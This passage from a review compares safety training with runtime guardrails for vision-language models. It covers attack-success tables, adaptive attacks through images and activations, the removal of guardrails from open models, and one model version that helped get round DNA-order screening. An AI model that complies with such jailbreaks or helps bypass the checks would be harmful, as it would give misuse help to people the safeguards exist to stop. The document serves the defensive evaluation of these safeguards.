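### An attacker who knows the defence

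Zhang and colleagues also tested MMAligner against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence. One attack altered the image's pixels to move the request away from the refusal boundary. The other changed the model's activations directly while it was running. They classed each answer as a refusal, a harmless failure (often incoherent text) or a coherent harmful answer.

| Harmful answers from MMAligner models | Attack through the image | Attack on the activations |
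|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5% | 20% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 5% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0% | 0% |

These results look good, but the image attack was a light test. It ran for only ten optimisation steps, and a determined attacker can run thousands. It was also optimised only to move the request along the safety direction, whereas an attacker could optimise directly for a harmful answer.

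The samples were also small, probably about 20 requests per model, since every percentage is a multiple of 5. With one success in 20, the true success rate could be as high as roughly 25%.

Zhang and colleagues play down the attack on the activations because it is impossible when a service hides the model's internals. But their main argument for training over guardrails is that people can remove a guardrail from an open model. Someone with a private copy of such a model can also change its activations, so the 30% on Qwen2.5-VL is the relevant figure in that case.

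Only MMAligner was tested against these attacks. It kept much of its protection when the attacks were mild, but the results don't show whether it is more robust than DREAM, AdaShield or a guard model.

### Two independent comparisons

*MMJ-Bench* compares fine-tuning on VLGuard with three guardrails, AdaShield, CIDER and JailGuard. CIDER cleans the image and checks how much this changes its similarity to the request. JailGuard alters the input several times and looks for inconsistent answers. The paper's averages cover different models for different defences, which distorts the ranking, so the table below uses only the four models that all the defences covered. The judge is the HarmBench classifier.

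| Attack success rate | No defence | Fine-tuning on VLGuard | AdaShield, adaptive version | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep lettering | 31.3% | 8.5% | 0.6% | not tested | 17.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench images | 25.3% | 7.5% | 1.7% | not tested | 15.3% |
| Optimised images (mild changes) | 33.1% | 2.6% | not tested | 3.9% | 23.1% |
| Optimised images (from noise) | 37.4% | 2.3% | not tested | 2.8% | 22.4% |

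AdaShield beat fine-tuning against attacks that use lettering and pictures, mainly because fine-tuning hardly helped Qwen-VL. Fine-tuning lowered FigStep's success rate on that model only from 42% to 33%, but it lowered every attack's success rate to zero on both LLaVA models. Fine-tuning and CIDER did about equally well against optimised images. The paper ranks CIDER first on most of these because it compares reductions in attack success rate, which depend on how vulnerable each set of models was to begin with.

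Fine-tuning affected usefulness more predictably than the runtime guardrails did, changing MM-Vet scores by between −2.5 and +2.8 points. CIDER and JailGuard lowered every model's score, and JailGuard halved Qwen-VL's. *MMJ-Bench* describes AdaShield's effect as minimal to positive, but LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 30.6 to 15.2 with AdaShield. All of these models are now old, and none of the attacks was designed to get around the defences.

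Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) cover more methods in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, with 13 attacks and 15 defences. They also judge attacks more strictly, counting one as successful only if the answer is harmful, fits the request and is detailed enough to be useful. However, they tested most of the runtime defences on GPT-4o, but VLGuard fine-tuning and the runtime defence CoCA on LLaVA-1.5, so the results can't be used to rank safety training against runtime defences.

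The results show how much a defence's success depends on the attack. Llama Guard 4, checking inputs for GPT-4o, cut the success rate from 12.87% to 1.27% on an attack that splits a harmful request between image and text, but barely changed it on FigStep (9.67% to 9.40%). QGuard, another input guard, cut the success rate from 56.60% to 0.13% on an attack that disguises the request as a decoding task. But the defence results include no harmless requests, so QGuard may block anything that looks scrambled.

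The same decoding attack succeeded only 0.67% of the time on undefended LLaVA-1.5, probably because the model was too weak to decode the request, in which case the result doesn't test its safety training. After fine-tuning on VLGuard, the rate rose to 1.13%. Jia and colleagues read this as a sign that fine-tuning can create new weaknesses, but the increase is tiny, and their text and table give different numbers.

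CoCA, which amplifies a safety instruction's effect on the model's choice of words, shows how poorly results can carry over between studies. On LLaVA-1.5, Jia and colleagues found that it cut the split-request attack's success rate from 20.20% to 0.33%, compared with 1.20% for fine-tuning. In Zhang and colleagues' test, models with CoCA refused only 27.75% of harmful MM-SafetyBench requests, fewer than with no defence. The scoring rules may explain some of the difference, since a vague answer counts as safe in Jia and colleagues' test but isn't necessarily a refusal in Zhang and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues also had to rebuild CoCA without its official code.

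### What a fair comparison needs

Every defence should run in its published form on the same models and requests, with settings chosen on separate data. If a method gets 200 training examples from the same source as a test set, the main result should come from a test set with a different source. For this reason, MMAligner's 99.96% on VLGuard is better evidence than its 99.81% on MM-SafetyBench.

Testers should also compare defences at the same level of over-refusal. Most defences have a setting that makes them stricter, such as how far they push the model's activations, the threshold of a guard model or the weight on refusals in training. The tester could adjust each defence until it refuses, say, 2% of harmless requests, and then measure attack success. Otherwise, one defence may beat the others only because its setting is stricter. Two controls are easy to run: a defence that refuses everything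 and one that pushes activations in a random direction. If either does well, the test is too easy to pass.

Measuring over-refusal takes far more harmless requests than researchers usually include. Zhang and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests only for MMAligner, and their results are consistent with an increase from 1 refusal to 3 among 240 requests. If that increase is typical and a service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, MMAligner would stop about 62 more harmful requests and refuse about 82 more harmless ones. Because the sample contains so few refusals, the true number of additional harmless requests refused could easily be close to zero or several times larger. The harmless requests should also resemble the attacks in form. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test set for guardrails, includes 22 variants of attack and also pairs harmless images with harmless text to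 check for false refusals.

Judges need to be checked against people on answers from both defended and undefended models. Li and Liu checked the judge for EviSafe, their test of whether models are safe for the right reasons, on a blind sample of 200 records. It agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of decisions about the models' ordinary answers, with a kappa of 0.89. Reports should also count refusals, harmful answers and useless answers separately, since a single rate can't distinguish a defence that makes the model refuse politely from one that makes its answers useless.

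Finally, each defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works, and all the attackers should have the same time and access. None of the four comparisons above does this for both families. An attacker of a closed service could send only text and images, and could not remove the guardrails. An attacker of an open model could remove the guardrails and fine-tune the model again. Even ordinary further training weakened MMAligner's protection, so a test of open models would have to include deliberate attempts to undo that protection.

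## How are training and guardrails combined?

Developers can train a VLM to refuse harmful requests and also run a separate guard model alongside it. The guard is useful only if it stops harmful requests that the VLM fails to refuse, and it will also block some harmless requests that the VLM would have answered.

### The arithmetic of two layers

How much a guard model adds to safety training depends on whether the guard and the VLM fail on the same requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety-trained VLM answers 10% of harmful requests and a guard model misses 20%. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the VLM would answer 100. If the guard's errors are independent of the VLM's, the guard misses 20 of those 100, so 2% of harmful requests succeed. But the guard misses 200 of the 1,000 requests overall, and those 200 could include all 100 that the VLM would answer, in which case 10% would still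 succeed with the guard in place.

The general rule is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{guard fails} \mid \text{model fails}).$$

The last term is the guard's miss rate on the harmful requests that the VLM would answer. It can be much higher than the guard's miss rate on all harmful requests, which tests of guard models usually measure.

Even a modest link between the failures matters. If the model fails at rate $m$, the guard fails at rate $g$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, then

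$$P(\text{both fail}) = mg + \rho\sqrt{m(1-m)\,g(1-g)} .$$

With rates of 10% and 20%, the square root is 0.12, so a correlation of 0.25 raises the share of successful requests from 2% to 5%. The share reaches its worst case of 10% at a correlation of two thirds.

False refusals add up too. Suppose the VLM refuses 5% of harmless requests and the guard blocks 3%. If these errors are independent, $0.95 \times 0.97$, or 92.15%, of harmless requests get past both, so the service refuses 7.85%. More overlap between the errors would lower this rate, but not below the VLM's own 5%.

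The rarer harmful requests are, the more harmless requests the guard blocks for each harmful one it receives. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones. The guard blocks 3% of the other 99,900, which is about 3,000 requests, or about 30 harmless requests blocked for every harmful one received.

The trade-off looks even worse after accounting for the VLM's own refusals. Training already stops 90 of the 100 harmful requests, and if the guard's failures are independent of the VLM's, the guard stops 8 of the remaining 10. It also adds about 2,850 false refusals to the VLM's own, or roughly 356 for each harmful answer it prevents. An operator might accept that many false refusals to block help with weapons but not to block crude jokes.

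### Why the same requests get past both

The simplest reason the VLM and the guard fail on the same requests is that some requests are harder to judge than others. In the next invented example, a tenth of harmful requests are disguised, and both the VLM and the guard do badly on them. Their overall failure rates are still 10% and 20%.

| | Plain requests | Disguised requests | All harmful requests |
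|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the total | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| VLM would answer | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| Guard misses | 12% | 92% | 20% |
| Both fail | 0.2% | 75.4% | 7.8% |

The failures are independent within each kind of request, yet 7.8% of all harmful requests succeed instead of 2%. An attacker also wouldn't send the average mixture, and one who sent only disguised requests would succeed three times in four.

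Shared training data can make this worse. If a developer trained a VLM and its guard on VLGuard, both could learn the same spurious cue from the opening words of its examples, and one change of wording would then get past both. Labels from another model carry a similar risk. Gemini labelled web images for ShieldGemma 2's training, so if a service used this guard to check Gemini, the two might make some of the same mistakes.

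A guard and a VLM can also share a vision encoder. He and colleagues, for example, used JudiAct to protect the same model it was fine-tuned from. If the shared encoder loses a small warning label on a bottle, neither model's later layers can recover it from the image vectors.

But two earlier results suggest that the encoder is only part of the problem. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, images altered to attack one VLM almost never worked on another, even when the two shared an encoder. On SSU-Bench, models missed hazards mostly because they failed to connect the picture with the request, and giving the guard a different encoder would not fix that.

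Overall attack success rates, such as those He and colleagues report, can't show how strongly the failures are correlated. With JudiAct, about 62% of the previously successful attacks on MM-SafetyBench still succeeded, but the same would happen with a guard that missed 62% of all harmful requests, independently of the VLM's failures. A tester could check for correlation by comparing the guard's miss rate on harmful requests that the VLM answers with its miss rate on those the VLM refuses. This takes no new data, only a record of both verdicts for each request.

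### In the weights or outside the model?

Some researchers think safety has to be built into a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues make this case for MMAligner, because anyone with a private copy of an open VLM can run it without a guardrail. Training also protects users whose operator never installed one.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* for a safety check outside the model. They discuss robots that use large general-purpose models, including VLMs, to interpret scenes and plan actions. Training improves a model's typical behaviour, but a robot will meet situations that its training didn't cover. If the model then makes a bad decision and safety exists only inside the model, nothing prevents the robot from acting on it.

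The proposed solution is a guardrail that the model can't bypass. A "decision gate" screens each plan and can reject it or ask the user to clarify. An "action gate" then checks the motor commands, and can slow the robot down or change its path. The guardrail shouldn't share weights or training objectives with the model it checks, and should share as little training data as possible. Developers could then test and update the guardrail separately.

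Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) argue in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that training makes bad behaviour less likely but can't guarantee its absence, because the training examples cover only a tiny part of what users might ask. They also point out that outside filters depend on fixed lists of categories and limited labelled data. A filter can therefore give the wrong verdict even if it always runs.

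This distinction matters when applying the robot argument to a VLM that answers questions. An action gate can calculate, without a language model, whether an arm will hit a wall, but no comparable calculation can determine whether an answer about a photograph would help someone commit a crime. The guard has to judge meaning, as the decision gate does, and that usually requires another large model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, so their errors may coincide, and that measuring their independence remains an open problem. Their case also rests on argument and imagined scenarios rather than a measured comparison.

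Which position is stronger depends on who controls the computer that runs the model. On a hosted service, users send requests to the operator's computers and can't switch off the guard, so Zhang and colleagues' main objection doesn't apply. The same is true when an honest company runs an open model for its customers, because they can't access the company's copy even though the weights are public.

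Someone who runs a private copy in order to misuse it can remove the guard. Zhang and colleagues are right that only training is then left, but that person can also retrain the model. Even ordinary further training weakened MMAligner's protection, and deliberate fine-tuning on harmful examples can do far more damage. Safety training makes misuse of an open model harder, but it is not "non-bypassable", because a person who can change the weights can bypass it as well as the guard.

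Hosted services also have reasons to keep both layers. A guard can miss a request, and an operator may turn it off for approved customers, such as researchers whose legitimate work triggers false alarms. The VLM's training is then the only safeguard against a careless or dishonest user among those customers.

Both layers can be used without setting each to its strictest level. Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot while it was still holding the pan. In their alternative, the decision gate lets the robot continue if the action gate can keep the pan at least a metre from the child, compared with 0.3 metres for an ordinary obstacle. The robot slows down and puts the pan farther away.

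The equivalent for a VLM would be a guard that passes on a borderline request with a specific warning, as JudiAct can, and blocks it only if the VLM can't answer safely. This could avoid some of the false refusals calculated above, but the outcome would then depend on whether the VLM follows the warning.

### A screener, a responder and a reviewer

*Agentic Moderation* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested such a combination on VLMs with different amounts of safety training. It calls each part an agent, meaning a model or program with one role in the process.

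1. The Shield sorts the image and text into 45 policy categories and chooses to block the request, reframe it or forward it. It also writes short instructions on what the answer should and shouldn't do.
2. The Responder, which is the VLM being protected, answers with those instructions in its prompt.
3. The Evaluator classifies the answer as a refusal, a completed request or a failure to follow the request, and scores its quality.
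4. The Reflector looks for harmful content in the answer. If it finds any, it describes the problem and a fix, and the Responder tries again.

In one example, the request is for a list of tools for generating fake business transactions. The Shield identifies this as fraud and instructs the Responder to explain scams without producing material that could be used in one. The Reflector then flags an answer for mentioning fake credit cards and payment gateways, and the rewritten answer covers made-up test data and practice payment systems instead.

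Ren and colleagues took 100 requests from each of five test sets, including FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and SIUO. They left out professional advice and political lobbying. The table compares each model alone with the same model plus the Shield and Reflector.

| | Attack success, alone | Attack success, moderated | Request not followed, alone | Request not followed, moderated | Refused, alone | Refused, moderated |
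|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% | 53% | 17% | 17% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71% | 63% | 9% | 9% | 20% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63% | 63% | 12% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 6% | 23% | 73% | 39% | 21% | 38% |

Moderation reduced attack success on the two LLaVA models, which had no dedicated safety training. It made no difference on Qwen2.5-VL, and attack success on Llama 3.2 Vision nearly quadrupled. The paper's summary gives a 7 to 19% reduction in attack success, which doesn't match these results.

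Llama's low rate of harmful answers without moderation reflected unhelpful output more than safety, so moderation probably didn't make a safe model dangerous. Without moderation, the model neither refused nor complied in 73% of cases, and in 97% of cases on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. That is odd for a safety-trained model and suggests a problem with how the researchers ran it. Moderation reduced these failures by 34 percentage points, with half becoming refusals and half becoming harmful answers.

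The averages also combine very different results for different attacks. On LLaVA-1.5, attack success fell from 37% to 2% on AdvBench and from 69% to 44% on MM-SafetyBench, but rose from 66% to 80% on FigStep's images of text. Attacks that put the request in a flowchart succeeded 96% of the time against LLaVA-1.6 and 99% against Qwen2.5-VL without moderation, and 98% and 100% with it. The extra layers did not help where these two models were weakest, and layers that fail on the same attacks add little protection when combined.

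Some of the remaining "successes" may be harmless. Ren and colleagues count a safe alternative answer as a refusal, but the Evaluator's published prompt includes only "hard refusal", failure to follow the request, and completion as options. The Evaluator might therefore count an answer that the Shield had successfully reframed as a completed harmful request, which would make moderation look worse than it is. The paper has no human check to settle this.

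The added delay looks moderate. The Shield took about 0.015 seconds per request and the Reflector about 1.5 seconds, compared with 9.5 seconds to generate an answer. A rewrite should take about as long as the original answer, so if the 1.5 seconds includes rewriting, the system rewrote at most about one answer in six. If it doesn't, the rewriting time must be part of the 9.5 seconds, and the added delay is longer than it appears.

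On MMBench, accuracy rose by 2 points for both LLaVA models and fell by 2 for Qwen2.5-VL and by 6 for Llama. Every score is an even percentage, which is consistent with a sample of only 50 questions, where one question is worth 2 points. The experiments include no harmless requests that sound harmful, so they don't measure over-refusal, the problem that a second layer is most likely to add.

### What developers use and report

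OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes an approach that layers model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Sandboxing confines a model to a restricted environment, and blocking safeguards stop a harmful request or answer. None of these layers is specific to images. The company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the safeguards for its latest models, and a review by Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, follows the card in separating safety training from real-time safeguards.

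An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why results for each layer matter. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks from AI, received several versions of the model before release. In one set of tasks, SecureBio asked the model to help get round the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Share of requests refused |
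|---|---|
| No biological safeguards in the model or around it | 0% |
| Early version, outside classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, outside classifiers off | 100% |
| Versions with full production safeguards | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test with their classifiers off, so the early GPT-6.2 Astra had lost a safeguard. A test of the whole system would not have revealed the change, because the outside classifiers blocked everything. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later, before the public release on November 17.

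The 2.1% figure somewhat overstates how much harmful help the early version gave, because it sometimes replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one before continuing. SecureBio warns, however, that the same help could still apply to a dangerous sequence. The updated results can't show whether both layers would fail on the same harder requests, because each layer refused every request in the test.

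This was a biology task for an AI agent and didn't test image inputs. SecureBio also gave the model a virology test that includes images. The model scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. But that score excludes refused questions because it measures knowledge, so it doesn't measure how well the safeguards handle images.

OpenAI treats image inputs as a separate subject in its safety reports. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a vision section among its tests of model safety. So do two October reports, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers two smaller models, and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the later GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI also has an image classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material. The classifier's model card, published in November (OpenAI, 2026), covers tests offline and in live use, and discusses precision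 in live use separately.

For a VLM, the most informative report would give results for the same image requests with the guards on and off, as SecureBio did for biology. It would also count how many requests each layer missed and how many both missed.

Meta and Google publish guard models for images, Llama Guard 3 Vision and ShieldGemma 2. The papers on these models measure how accurately each guard classifies content, but not how safe a VLM is when a guard protects it. The results also can't replace tests of Meta's or Google's services, which may not use the published guards.

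Anthropic's chief executive announced in November that the company would hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters, which operate outside the model, improve (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. The decision covers misuse in general rather than images in particular, but it suggests that Anthropic doesn't consider training its models to refuse sufficient for a public release.

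*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Securing the weights also protects the filters, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without them, just as they could run an open model without a guard.
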